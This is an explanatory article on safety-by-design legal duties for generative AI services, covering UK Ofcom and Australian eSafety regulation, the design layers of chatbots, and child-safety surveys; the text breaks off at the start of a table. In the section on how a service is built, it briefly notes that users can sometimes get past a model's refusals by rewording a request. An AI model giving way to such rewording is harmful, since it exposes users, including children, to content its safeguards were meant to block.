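# Safety-by-design duties for companies that deploy generative AI

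## What is a safety-by-design duty?

A safety-by-design duty legally requires a company to work out how its service could foreseeably harm people, and to reduce that harm before launch and for as long as the service runs. Whether a company has met the duty depends on how much care it took, not on whether anyone has been harmed.

Lawmakers wrote the first online duties of this kind mainly for social media. They are now applying them to generative AI, systems such as chatbots and image generators that produce new text, pictures, sound or video on request. Children are a large part of the reason. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that eight in ten children in the UK use AI chatbots, compared with two thirds of adults, and that both groups turn to them for companionship. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, says in *New safety advisory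 warns unrestricted chatbots threaten child development* that the makers of most AI chatbots did not design them with safety in mind.

### Liability for content and removal after notice

Two older approaches focus on individual items, such as posts, pictures or messages. Publisher liability makes a company liable for each unlawful item it carries, as a newspaper is for a libel. This works when editors read everything before publication, but it scales badly to a service whose users post millions of items a day. The other approach, used in the EU's e-Commerce Directive of 2000, applies to companies that merely host other people's material. A host is immune until it becomes aware of an unlawful item, and stays immune if it then removes the item quickly.

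Woods and Perrin (2019) argued in *Online harm reduction* that both approaches start in the wrong place. Lorna Woods is a professor of internet law, and William Perrin is a former UK government official who helped create the regulator Ofcom. They wanted regulators to look at "system not content", meaning the software, the terms of service and the money spent on enforcing them, all of which a company chooses.

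Generative AI strengthens the case for a safety-by-design duty. Suppose a companion chatbot, designed to act as a friend or partner, encourages a 14-year-old to hide an eating disorder. Under publisher liability, the parties would argue about whether the message was unlawful and who was legally the speaker. Removing the message after notice would achieve almost nothing, because only the child has seen it and the model can write a similar one to the next child. Under a safety-by-design duty, a regulator can ask whether the company expected children to use the chatbot, how it tested conversations about food and weight, and what it changed as a result.

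A safety-by-design duty usually adds to the older rules. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, keeps the rules on removing illegal content after notice and adds duties for the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks.

### Where the idea comes from

The oldest source of safety-by-design duties is workplace safety law. The UK's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* obliges every employer to protect employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". The settled meaning of that phrase is that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it would remove. Woods and Perrin note from the case law that an employer does not breach the duty by failing to guard against an unknown danger. The Act mostly lets employers choose their precautions, based on a risk assessment.

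Later rules indicate which precautions employers should prefer. *The Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999* list nine principles of prevention, which come from a European directive of 1989. The list starts with avoiding risks, goes on to include combating risks at source and replacing dangerous things with safer ones, and ends with giving employees instructions.

Safety engineers teach much the same preference as the hierarchy of controls. The version in the US public health agency CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls* has five levels, with the most effective first:

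1. Elimination: stop using the toxic chemical.
2. Substitution: print with plant-based ink instead of solvent-based ink.
3. Engineering controls: put a barrier or ventilation between the hazard and the worker.
4. Administrative controls: train people, rotate jobs, restrict who may enter.
5. Personal protective equipment: hand out respirators and hard hats.

The top three measures rank higher because they need little from the worker, whereas a respirator protects only someone who wears it correctly on every shift. According to the CDC, elimination and substitution can be the hardest measures to add to an existing process but may be the simplest and cheapest at the design stage. This is the main practical argument for safety by design in any industry.

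Data protection law applied the idea to software. Article 25 of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), the UK's version of an EU law, requires any organisation that decides how and why to process personal data to put safeguards in place both when it chooses its methods and while it processes the data. The organisation may take account of cost, the state of the art and the likelihood and severity of the risks, a standard close to "reasonably practicable". Article 25 also covers default settings, which must not open a person's data to an indefinite number of people unless that person chooses it. Section 81 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* amends the article to add "children's higher protection matters".

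The phrase "Safety by Design", with its capital letters, is the name of an Australian initiative that began in 2018. In setting out its principles, the eSafety Commissioner (2019) contrasted thinking about safety during development with retrofitting it after users have come to harm. There are three principles, and the eSafety Commissioner's *Safety by Design* lists practical steps under each:

- Service provider responsibility means that the burden of safety should never fall on the user alone. A company should make named people accountable for safety and write risk and impact assessments.
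- User empowerment and autonomy covers the tools that people use to protect themselves, which should start at their safest settings. Companies should also check every feature for risks before releasing it.
- Transparency and accountability asks companies to publish, among other things, a yearly assessment of reported abuse and figures on how well their moderation works.

Much of eSafety's version of safety by design is ordinary moderation, such as report buttons and procedures for contacting the police, so it covers more than what an engineer would call design.

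The legal form of the duty comes from Woods and Perrin. *Internet Harm Reduction* (Woods and Perrin, 2019) recounts that they began publishing blog posts in February 2018 calling for a statutory duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. Their main analogy was a public place such as an office, a bar or a theme park, whose owner has to keep visitors reasonably safe without controlling what they say to each other. The fuller version of their draft, from April 2019, required an operator to ensure, so far as reasonably practicable, that users are "free from harm arising from its operation or use". It gave weaker protection to people who do not use the service, such as a woman whose intimate pictures appear on a site she never joined. A regulator would run a cycle borrowed from pollution control, in which harm is measured with agreed tests, the company has to spend money on reducing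 it, and the tests are run again.

The UK government took up the approach in a 2019 White Paper, according to the Carnegie UK Trust, the charity that published the proposal. Jeremy Wright, the minister responsible at the time, still defends the choice, arguing that a list of dos and don'ts for online platforms goes out of date almost as soon as it is written (*The Online Safety Act*, transcript of evidence, House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, 2026).

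Others doubt that companies can anticipate enough for safety by design to work, and *Is Safety by Design Ever Feasible in an Uncertain World* (Howell, 2026) questions whether it is workable at all. Legal duties partly address this concern by covering only foreseeable harm and requiring only reasonably practicable precautions. These limits are harder to apply to a chatbot than to a machine such as a lathe, because a chatbot can discuss almost any subject.

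### How a generative AI service is built

A company that wants to prevent a chatbot from coaching a child in disordered eating can act at seven layers, some of which can be much more effective than others.

The first layer is training data. A developer trains a model on an enormous collection of text, and often images, until the model can predict or reproduce the patterns in it. The developer can remove some of the hazard by leaving out forums that promote starvation. But filtering can also remove useful material, and a model that is trained on nothing about eating disorders will fail to recognise one.

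The next stage is post-training, in which the developer trains the model further on chosen examples and on ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and declines some requests. This changes how the model tends to behave much more than it changes the information stored in it, so users can sometimes get an answer to a declined request by rewording it.

System instructions are text that the deployer places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. They set the chatbot's name, tone and rules, such as offering a helpline if someone mentions purging. A deployer can rewrite them in minutes. The model normally follows them, but it isn't guaranteed to.

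Input and output filters are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that check the user's message before it reaches the main model and the reply before it reaches the user. They can block either one or substitute a prepared answer. They still run when a user has persuaded the main model to give an answer it should refuse. Filters miss some dangerous content and block some harmless content, and a filter strict enough to catch every dangerous reply about food will also block some recipes.

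The remaining layers belong to the product around the model. Product defaults are the settings a new user starts with, such as whether the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, whether romantic role play is on, and whether it sends the first message to draw people back. Access limits determine who can use which features and how much, through age assurance (methods of estimating or verifying a user's age), paid accounts or daily caps. Monitoring means reviewing logs and user reports and running automated searches for patterns after launch. Without it, a company may not learn that the other six layers are failing.

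The hierarchy of controls maps only roughly onto these layers. Dropping romantic role play is elimination. A filter resembles an engineering control, and a one-line warning that the chatbot can make mistakes belongs near the bottom, since it works only if the user reads and acts on it. Elimination is harder to apply to the model itself. A factory can usually do without a particular solvent, but the knowledge that makes a model dangerous is often the same knowledge that makes it useful.

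### What a deployer controls

The developer is the company that trains the model, and the deployer is the company that offers it to users. A company that does both controls every layer. Many deployers instead license another company's model. They either send requests to the developer's servers or download the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run it themselves. Contracts vary, but the usual division looks like this.

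| Layer | Model runs on the developer's servers | Deployer runs downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developer | Developer |
| Post-training | Developer, though some let deployers add a limited amount | Developer first, then the deployer if it wishes |
| System instructions | Deployer, within the developer's terms | Deployer |
| Input and output filters | Each can run its own | Deployer |
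| Product defaults | Deployer | Deployer |
| Access limits | Deployer for its users, developer for the deployer's account | Deployer |
| Monitoring | Deployer for its service, developer for requests to the model | Deployer |

A deployer cannot clean the training data of a model it licenses, but it can choose a safer model (substitution, in the hierarchy of controls) or leave out a feature it cannot make safe (elimination). Having only licensed the model is a poor excuse for a harm that an age check or a different default would have prevented, though it is a better one when the harm comes from a flaw in the model itself that the developer knew about but did not disclose.

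Workplace law has dealt with a similar split for decades. Section 6 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* puts duties on anyone who designs, makes, imports or supplies equipment for use at work. They must test it, tell buyers the conditions for using it safely, and update that information if a serious risk emerges. A supplier may rely on someone else's tests where reasonable, and its duty covers only matters within its control. A buyer's written undertaking to take specified safety steps relieves the supplier of part of its duty. Online safety laws mostly put the duty on whoever provides the service, and do not divide it as clearly between developer and deployer.

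The term "provider" means different things in different laws. Under the UK's Online Safety Act and the EU's Digital Services Act, the provider of a service is normally the deployer, but under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model is its developer.

### Duties, codes and principles

Documents about safety by design differ in legal force, and companies sometimes cite the weaker ones as if they were conclusive. eSafety's three principles are voluntary. They encourage companies to act, but ignoring them is not in itself illegal. Woods and Perrin concluded that a voluntary code for social media in the UK was insufficient.

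A binding duty comes from a statute, and a regulator can penalise a company that breaches it. Such duties tend to be broad, so codes of practice set out in more detail how companies can meet them. A code's legal force depends on the country. In the UK, a company that adopts the measures in Ofcom's codes counts as complying with the duties they cover, but it may choose other measures if it can show that they meet those duties. In Australia, industry bodies have drafted codes that eSafety registers and can then enforce. Regulators can also revise a code faster than a parliament can amend an Act. For example, Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2025) added further safety measures.

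A drawback of codes is that a broad duty can shrink in practice to the measures its code lists. Woods told the Communications and Digital Committee that Ofcom's codes concentrate on takedown systems and age checks, both of which the Act specifically mentions.

### The three regulators

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which covers search services and "user-to-user" services, where people share content with each other. Two ministers conceded in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) that the Act did not cover a chatbot that draws only on its own model and has no sharing features. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, should bring such chatbots under the rules on illegal content, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026).

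The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's national online safety regulator, registers the industry codes under the Online Safety Act 2021, which has been its main statute. On 25 November 2026 Parliament passed a Digital Duty of Care Act, which requires companies to reduce the risk of harm before it occurs. The new Act explicitly covers AI chatbots and carries fines of up to 5% of a company's global revenue, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026).

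The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Digital Services Act of 2022 against the largest services, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The companies that run them must assess and reduce "systemic risks", the society-wide harms that a very large platform can cause. Smaller services do not have this duty, and national authorities supervise most of them. The Commission can also supervise a chatbot if it is a feature of a very large platform or search engine, or if it grows large enough to count as one.

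## How does Ofcom judge the design of an AI service?

Ofcom can judge a chatbot's design only if the chatbot, or the service that contains it, fits one of the categories in the Online Safety Act, because Ofcom has no general power over AI. Those categories depend on what people can do with a service, which is a poor measure of how dangerous it is.

### Which chatbots the Act covers

Ofcom explained the categories in November 2024 in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024), which set out three ways a service can fall under the Act. It published the letter after an American teenager died, having formed a relationship with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, and after people built chatbots to act as "virtual clones" of dead children, including Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. Ofcom restated the categories a year later in *AI chatbots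 and online regulation* (2025).

| What the chatbot does | Legal category | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Lets users share its output with each other, talk to it in a group, or publish characters they have made | User-to-user service | Risk assessments, illegal content duties, children's safety duties |
| Searches more than one website or database | Search service | Similar duties, adapted to search results |
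| Generates pornographic images, video or audio | Pornography service | Highly effective age assurance |
| None of these | Outside the Act as passed in 2023 | None |

The first category is broader than its name suggests. If users can publish characters to a library for other people to try, Ofcom treats everything those characters generate as user-generated content, and it regulates an AI-made fraud video the same way as a human-made one. But some conversations on a regulated service can still fall outside the Act. Ofcom defines user-generated content as material that other users can encounter, and a reply that only one person sees, from a character the company built, is hard to fit into that definition.

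It has been unclear whether some AI services fall into the search category. Ofcom described ChatGPT as an AI search chatbot in *The Era of Answer Engines* (2025), which suggests that the search duties apply to it. But in the same month, MLex reported that Ofcom had admitted that ChatGPT and similar chatbots fall into a grey area, and quoted Ofcom official Mark Bunting describing the regulator's approach as "case by case".

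The pornography category covers images, video and audio, so it does not include sexual role play in text alone. Its duty is also much narrower, as a company that falls only into this category must keep children out, but the Act does not require it to assess how its chatbot might affect adult users.

That left the large gap that two ministers have since conceded, and the results could be perverse. Adding web search to a homework helper brought it into scope, while a companion chatbot that a lonely child confided in every night could stay out if it had no share button. Andy Burrows, who runs the suicide prevention charity the Molly Rose Foundation, complained in April 2025 that Ofcom had repeatedly declined to say whether chatbots could trigger the illegal content duties (The Star's *Regulation of AI chatbots is muddled and confused, UK charity warns* (2025)). Ofcom had already told some chatbot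 companies in its open letter to prepare for those duties, so his complaint was fairest about standalone chatbots.

In January 2026, ministers were still exploring the question, according to *Internet*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026). The Crime and Policing Act followed in April and, as MLex reported, should bring standalone chatbots under the rules on illegal content.

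This change closes only part of the gap because it covers only illegal content, and much of what the children's duties address is legal, including a good deal of material that promotes extreme dieting. The existing duties are also designed for posts that other people can see, so Ofcom will probably need new guidance before it can judge a private conversation against them.

### The duties themselves

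Under section 1 of the Act, the duties are meant to ensure, among other things, that services are "safe by design", with a higher standard of protection for children than for adults. Because this is a statement of purpose, Ofcom cannot fine a company simply for failing to be safe by design. It has to find a breach of a more specific duty.

Section 10 sets out the main duties on illegal content. A user-to-user service must take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering "priority" illegal content, which includes terrorism, child sexual abuse and fraud. It must also reduce the risk that criminals use the service to commit those offences, and take down any illegal content swiftly once it becomes aware of it. The takedown duty resembles the older rule of removal after notice. Safety by design falls under the duty to prevent, which section 10 applies to the design of functions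 and algorithms as well as to moderation.

The children's safety duties, in section 12, apply to services that children are likely to use. The strictest rule concerns "primary priority content", meaning pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Companies must use systems designed to prevent children of any age from encountering it. For "priority content", such as bullying, hatred, violence and dangerous stunts, they must protect the age groups at risk. A third category covers other content that could significantly harm an appreciable number of children. Search services have a weaker duty to minimise the risk of children encountering primary priority content.

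If a user-made character on a companion app coaches a 14-year-old to skip meals, its messages are very likely primary priority content, so the company needs a system designed to stop them from reaching her. That system must include highly effective age assurance unless the company bans such material for everyone. A company that does ban it must still make the ban work, which with a generative model takes much more than adding a line to the terms of service.

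### The risk assessment, step by step

A company first works out whether children are likely to use its service. If it does not check ages effectively, it must assume that children can use the service, then consider whether a significant number do or would want to. It writes one risk assessment for illegal content and, if children are likely users, a second for content harmful to them.

Ofcom's guidance divides each assessment into four steps, shown here for a hypothetical companion app that is popular with teenagers and lets people publish characters for others to talk to.

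1. The company identifies the kinds of content it has to assess. Ofcom's guidance on illegal content originally listed 17 priority kinds. The company also consults Ofcom's risk profiles, which link features of a service to particular harms, and Ofcom's *Children's Register of Risks*, which gathers the evidence on harm to children.
2. It estimates how likely each harm is on its own service and how severe it would be, and rates the risk as high, medium, low or negligible. Complaints and incident records are the minimum evidence. Larger or riskier services should add better evidence, such as product tests or advice from outside experts.
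3. It chooses measures to deal with the risks it has found, puts them in place and records what it did.
4. It reports the results to senior managers, checks whether the measures are working and reviews the assessment at least once a year.

The second step matters most for a chatbot. Complaints are a weak guide to what children encounter. In an Ofcom survey of social media and similar services, only 12% of the children who recalled harmful content had reported it to the service. The companion app's provider would learn far more by running several thousand test conversations about food from accounts that appear to belong to 14-year-olds. Ofcom can reject an assessment that is not "suitable and sufficient", and it pressed Snapchat to redo one that understated the likelihood of illegal content.

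The Act also requires a company to carry out a further assessment before it makes any significant change to "any aspect of a service's design or operation". This is the closest the Act comes to an enforceable rule of safety by design, because the company has to think about harm while it can still change or drop the feature. If the company behind the companion app plans to let characters remember earlier conversations, it must first assess the risks of doing so. For example, a character that remembers a child's target weight could reinforce it every day.

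The rule is hard to apply to AI because a deployer can rewrite a chatbot's system instructions in minutes, and a developer can replace the underlying model without the deployer's involvement. There is also no numerical threshold for a "significant" change. A sensible reading would include any change of model that could alter how the chatbot handles a risk already rated medium or high. But a deployer could argue that it did not make the change when a developer releases an unannounced update, and the Act puts the duty on the provider of the service.

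### Proportionate measures and the codes

Most of the safety duties require only "proportionate" measures. Under the Act, the findings of the latest risk assessment and the size and capacity of the provider are particularly relevant to what is proportionate. Because the provider's size and capacity count, the standard is less strict than "reasonably practicable" in workplace law, under which an employer generally cannot use a lack of money as an excuse.

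Ofcom's codes of practice use thresholds to keep measures proportionate. Some measures apply to every service, some only to those with more than 7 million monthly users in the UK, and others to services of any size that have a medium or high risk of a particular harm. A start-up with ten staff and a risky companion app therefore cannot rely on its size to avoid these measures. But it has an incentive to underrate its risks, because a lower rating can mean fewer measures. This is a large part of why Ofcom puts so much effort into risk assessments.

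Section 49 gives strong legal protection to a company that follows a code. On its face, it protects the company even if the company's own assessment has found a risk for which the code contains no measure. Most compliance departments will prefer that certainty to measures of their own, which they would have to justify to Ofcom.

The content of the codes therefore matters, and Ofcom wrote them with social media in mind. The open letter named five measures from the draft codes as useful against the risks of generative AI: a named person accountable for compliance, a moderation function that takes content down quickly, enough trained staff to run it, highly effective age assurance, and a usable complaints process. These measures belong to two layers of a generative AI service, access limits and monitoring. A company could adopt all five without changing its training data, post-training, system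 instructions or the personality of any character.

This protection does not cover the duty to carry out a risk assessment, so Ofcom can tell a company that its assessment is inadequate even if the company follows the codes faithfully. For now, this power is probably Ofcom's best way to ask how a model behaves.

### Novi and the problem of companions

On 15 January 2026 Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into whether Novi Ltd, which offers a companion chatbot at joi.com, used highly effective age assurance to keep children away from pornographic material. The service had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025, including between 100,000 and 300,000 in the UK. *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*, by the law firm Katten, also discusses the duty to assess whether children can access the service.

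Ofcom had not decided the case by June 2026, when its *Investigation into Novi Ltd's compliance* (2026) still listed it as open. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases ask a court to have the site blocked. Fines under the same age-check programme have sometimes been far smaller. Ofcom imposed a £50,000 fine on Itai Tech Ltd, whose site Undress.cc produces fake nude images, taking into account that the company had withdrawn the site from UK users.

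Even a decision against Novi would reveal little about how Ofcom judges the design of an AI companion, because the case concerns who can access the service, not whether a character discourages users from logging off or how it responds when someone mentions suicide.

Ofcom addressed that broader subject in *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions published on 24 November. *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), by the Irish online safety education group Children of the Digital Age, reports that Ofcom's paper considers risks beyond individual harmful messages. A companion can seem attentive, adapt to what a person tells it and offer reassurance, and the harm may lie in how the relationship develops over weeks. A child who asks a chatbot to settle every quarrel with her friends may come to depend on it even if none of its messages breaks a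 rule.

This is difficult to deal with under an Act built around content. The Children's Register helps by allowing for cumulative harm, but the children's duties still depend on there being some content that is harmful to children, and a thousand friendly, unremarkable replies may contain none. A discussion paper also creates no duties, so it is best read as a sign of what Ofcom might do next.

The survey that Ofcom published on the same day gives some idea of the scale. It covered 2,004 children aged 8 to 17, and their parents, in August and September 2026. Children of the Digital Age reports that 53% of the children who used chatbots did so for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* reports that 35% of those who used chatbots did so daily. Combining the 9% with the share of children who use chatbots gives about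 7% of children who go online using them for company or someone to talk to. This figure measures only use, and some of those children will simply be enjoying a story. It will also miss children who ask chatbots for advice about their lives but wouldn't call that company.

### Did children's exposure to harmful content fall?

The best evidence on whether Ofcom's approach works comes from social media. Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences* (2026) compares two waves of a survey of 11- to 17-year-olds, one before the children's duties took effect on 25 July 2025 and one about four months after. Researchers showed the children a list of 18 to 20 types of harmful content and asked which they had come across in the past four weeks.

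| | Spring 2025 (1,396 children) | November–December 2025 (1,625 children) |
|---|---|---|
| Saw any listed harmful content | 70% | 73% |
| Saw the most harmful kinds (primary priority content) | 30% | 31% |
| Saw bullying content | 58% | 62% |
| Saw something inappropriate that upset, scared or disturbed them | 29% | 24% |

Ofcom treats the first two rows as showing no change and the rise in bullying content as significant. With simple random samples of this size, the margin of error on the change in the first row would be about three percentage points either way, so the survey could easily have missed a small improvement but would probably have picked up a large one.

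The fall in the last row is encouraging. Ofcom suggests that the most extreme material may have become rarer, but warns that children's memories of what upset them are unreliable. The headline measure has a different weakness, because it counts a child who saw fifty harmful videos in the first wave and one in the second the same way both times. However, the number of different types of harmful content that children recalled, nearly five on average, did not change much either, so it is less likely that the headline measure missed a big improvement.

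Section 63 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* requires Ofcom to review how much harmful content children encounter and how severe the harm is. Ofcom's first report under that section, in October 2026, covered a longer period, the first nine months of the duties. Ofcom again found no significant change in the share of children exposed, and no new evidence that the effects on them had become more or less severe (EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026)). The headline on a Press Association story by William (2026), *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK*, overstates this finding because the surveys had no comparison group, so nobody knows what would have happened without the Act.

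Age checks became more common. The share of children with social media profiles who said a service had asked them to prove their age rose from 41% to 51%, and among those children, encounters with facial age estimation rose from 5% to 28%. But personal feeds remained the most common route to harmful content, at 35% compared with 37% before.

None of these exposure figures covers conversations with standalone chatbots. Ofcom is starting to collect more direct evidence. Its *Transparency notice* (2026) describes fictional accounts, with ages from 13 to 17, that staff use to see what social media and video services show to children. The notice also describes separate research on chatbots. Test accounts would suit companion chatbots well, since researchers could hold the same long conversation with each service and compare the results.

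### Does Ofcom use less power than it has?

Three people who helped to shape the Act think so. Jeremy Wright, Lorna Woods and Damian Collins, a former minister who chaired Parliament's scrutiny of the draft bill, gave evidence to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 3 November 2026. The first question was about the exposure findings, and Wright answered that "the Act allows for more action than the regulator is prepared to take". The witnesses have not had a chance to correct the transcript. Wright and Woods acknowledged that they might be biased, since the approach was partly theirs.

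Collins told the committee that Ofcom had denied in its written evidence that platforms have any obligation to look proactively for illegal content, although section 10 contains a duty to prevent people from encountering it. He added that Canada's new Safe Social Media Act expressly rules out a duty to scan, which suggests that legislatures write such an exemption into law when they want one.

Collins has a good case on the wording of section 10, because it is hard to see how a company could prevent people from encountering illegal content if it waits for complaints. But the duty is to take proportionate measures, which is much less than scanning everything, and Schedule 4 to the Act stops Ofcom's codes from recommending automated analysis of private communications. Ofcom's codes already recommend that some services scan for known child abuse images, and Ofcom announced tougher rules in *Platforms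 must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026), two weeks after the hearing. The two sides may be closer in practice than they sounded. Prevention matters more for chatbots than for social media, because a harmful private reply has usually done its damage before anyone could take it down.

Woods complained that the codes concentrate on what the Act mentions by name. That is a little harsh, since under the children's code riskier services should also filter harmful material out of children's feeds. She admitted that she had expected Ofcom to go further even without an explicit instruction in the legislation. The government did give Ofcom a political signal by including safety by design among the strategic priorities it proposed for the regulator, according to Pinsent Masons' *Online Safety Act duties cover gen-AI and chatbots, Ofcom confirms*. In March 2026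 Ofcom went further and demanded that platforms provide safer feeds and stop testing products on children, as the Christian charity CARE recounts in *Ofcom increases scrutiny on YouTube and TikTok over child safety* (2026). By May it had publicly expressed concern about some of the responses. But a public demand has no legal force of its own, and a company that follows the codes can safely ignore it.

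Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, had given the regulator's side two weeks earlier, in the Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026). He said a team of 450 people had spent a year and a half writing codes, and argued that Ofcom has nothing to measure a company against until a code exists. He also said that Meta had sued Ofcom three times, and that Ofcom's head of legal was one of two people in court that week against 50 lawyers from Meta, TikTok and X. Ofcom would push, he said, but would not take "stupid" risks on key legal cases. Where it reached the limits of the Act, as it had with a suicide forum, it might ask the government for more powers.

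He is right about the timing. Under the Act, the main safety duties apply only once the first code for them is in force, so Ofcom could not have enforced the children's duties before July 2025. Woods herself told the Lords that enforcement had barely begun and that it was too early to judge the regime. But the time it took to write the codes does not explain what Ofcom left out of them. Schedule 4 may partly explain the omissions, because it requires code measures to be clear, detailed, proportionate and technically feasible. An age check can meet that test much more easily than a rule about how attached a chatbot should make its users.

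If Ofcom brings only the cases it is confident of winning, the courts will never settle how far the duties on design extend, and companies will go on treating the codes as the limit of what they must do. But losing an important case could narrow the Act for years. Wright is probably right that Ofcom already has the powers it needs over companion apps that let users share characters, because nothing obvious in section 12 prevents it from writing code measures on memory, role play or long conversations with children. But Parliament would have to extend the children's duties before Ofcom could act against a standalone companion that harms a child through legal conversation.

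## How has Australia's eSafety Commissioner tested AI services?

The main Australian rules apply to a chatbot whether or not users can share what it generates. eSafety's powers therefore cover standalone companion chatbots, which can fall outside most of Ofcom's children's duties. eSafety has used those powers mostly to question companies about their safeguards. Its enforcement has focused on "nudify" services, which alter photographs to make people appear naked and whose dangers are obvious without much technical testing.

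### The three instruments

Before Parliament passed the new digital duty of care, eSafety had three main instruments for generative AI, all under the Online Safety Act 2021.

| | Basic Online Safety Expectations | Industry standard | Age-restricted material codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | The government | eSafety | Industry bodies, subject to registration by eSafety |
| Companies covered | Online services, including AI companions | Websites and apps, including high-impact generative AI services and model distribution platforms | Most kinds of online service, including AI chatbots, search engines and app stores |
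| Harms covered | Risks to Australians' online safety, especially children's | Child sexual exploitation, terrorism, and other material about crime, violence or drugs | Pornography, high-impact violence, suicide, self-harm and disordered eating |
| Before release | No filing or approval | A risk assessment for many services, though not for high-impact generative AI | The company rates its own risk in writing, without needing approval |
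| Maximum penalty | A$825,000 a day for failing to answer a notice | A$49.5 million | A$49.5 million for breaching a direction to comply |

The Expectations are the broadest and weakest of the three. They describe reasonable steps that the government wants companies to take, but a company doesn't face a fine just for falling short of them. eSafety can, however, require a company to explain what it is doing to meet them. According to eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices*, it can demand a single report or regular reports, and it can publish summaries of the answers.

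### The standard for high-impact generative AI

eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) has applied since 22 December 2024 to services with users in Australia, wherever the company is based. Its strictest AI rules cover any "high impact generative AI" service. This is one that people can use to generate material that Australia's classification system would rate X18+, the rating for explicit pornography, or refuse to classify at all. eSafety (2024) gave pornography generators and some nudify apps as examples.

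A service leaves this category if its controls make the risk of generating such material "immaterial". This rewards safety by design, because a company that builds good enough filters into its image generator avoids a long list of duties. However, the company makes the first judgement about its own filters, and the standard sets no numerical threshold for "immaterial". If a filter missed one attempt in 10,000, a service that received a million attempts would still produce 100 such images.

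A company in the category must prevent its service from generating child sexual exploitation material or material that promotes terrorism. It must regularly test its models for this risk and promptly fix what it finds. It must also be able to detect child sexual abuse material automatically in training data, prompts and outputs. These duties regulate the model itself much more than the five measures that Ofcom recommended in its open letter.

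Many services need a risk assessment within the six months before launch, but high-impact generative AI services are exempt, presumably because the standard already treats them as dangerous. They do need an assessment before any material change that could increase the risk. They must also identify and build in the features and settings that would best reduce the risk. Oddly, a nudify app could therefore launch without a written risk assessment but need one to add a riskier feature, although the duty to prevent illegal images would apply from its first day.

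The standard also leaves a gap between the duties of developers and deployers. A company that supplies a trained model for other businesses to build into their products falls in the lowest risk tier and has few duties. The deployer must then detect abuse material in training data it may never have seen. According to a note in the standard, some deployers lack the necessary "visibility and control" and must rely on other measures. That is fair to the deployer, but it can mean that nobody has a firm duty to clean the training data of a licensed model.

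Model distribution platforms, the websites where people upload models for others to use, have a lighter duty. Their terms must require uploaders to take appropriate steps to stop their models being used to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, and the platforms must enforce those terms when they learn of a breach. Hugging Face, a large platform, changed its terms after eSafety raised concerns about Australians misusing models it hosted. Even after removing a dangerous model, a platform cannot filter what people do with copies they have already downloaded.

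### The codes in force since March 2026

eSafety registered the last six of the nine age-restricted material codes, including those that cover chatbots, in September 2025, and could do so only if each provided "appropriate community safeguards", according to eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*. It had pressed the industry drafters to strengthen them, because the measures for companion chatbots did not at first extend to companions inside social media and messaging services, as eSafety recounts. Bird & Bird's *Digital Duty of Care*, by an international law firm, describes a separate risk assessment that services with a companion feature must now carry out.

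Most of the duties began on 9 March 2026. eSafety's *Age-Restricted Material Codes* (2026) gives later dates for some age checks: 27 June for search engines and 9 September for app stores. It also names AI chatbots among eSafety's first enforcement priorities and says eSafety will look for systemic failures, not individual incidents.

eSafety's *Schedule 6- Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025) contains the rules for most standalone chatbots. A company whose service could generate restricted material rates the risk that Australian children will use it to generate each of five kinds: pornography, other highly explicit sexual material, self-harm material, high-impact violence, and instructions for violence. A high risk puts the service in Tier 1 for that kind of material, a moderate risk in Tier 2 and a low risk in Tier 3. A companion app might be in Tier 3 for violence and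 Tier 1 for self-harm. If a service exists mainly to generate one of the five kinds, it is automatically in Tier 1 for that kind.

The company must write down its method and the reasons for its ratings. It must also take account of published guidance on safety by design where relevant, so eSafety's voluntary principles have a modest legal role.

A company whose companion chatbot can generate sexually explicit, highly violent or self-harm material must confirm that a user is an adult before giving them access to that material. eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online* explains that the company can check at login or when someone tries to generate the material. It can avoid age checks by preventing its chatbot from generating the material for anyone. The company behind the chatbot that coaches a 14-year-old to skip meals would therefore have to block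 that advice for everyone or check her age, even though the conversation is private and the advice may be legal. Companion chatbots must also provide crisis and mental health information, according to eSafety.

### The companion notices

On 16 October 2025 eSafety sent notices under the Expectations to the companies behind four companion services: Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI. For the period from July to September 2025, eSafety asked about age checks, enforcement of the terms of service, safety staff, training data, fine-tuning, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and the filtering of prompts and outputs. According to eSafety, Commissioner Julie Inman Grant told the companies to show how they were designing their services "to prevent harm, not just respond to it".

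eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, published in March 2026, reports that none of the four had robust age checks. They relied on app store ratings, on users declaring their own age, or on both. At the time, the Apple App Store's age check worked only if a parent had turned on parental controls. Chai took no action even when it found users below its minimum age, while the other three said they permanently banned or suspended them.

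| | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
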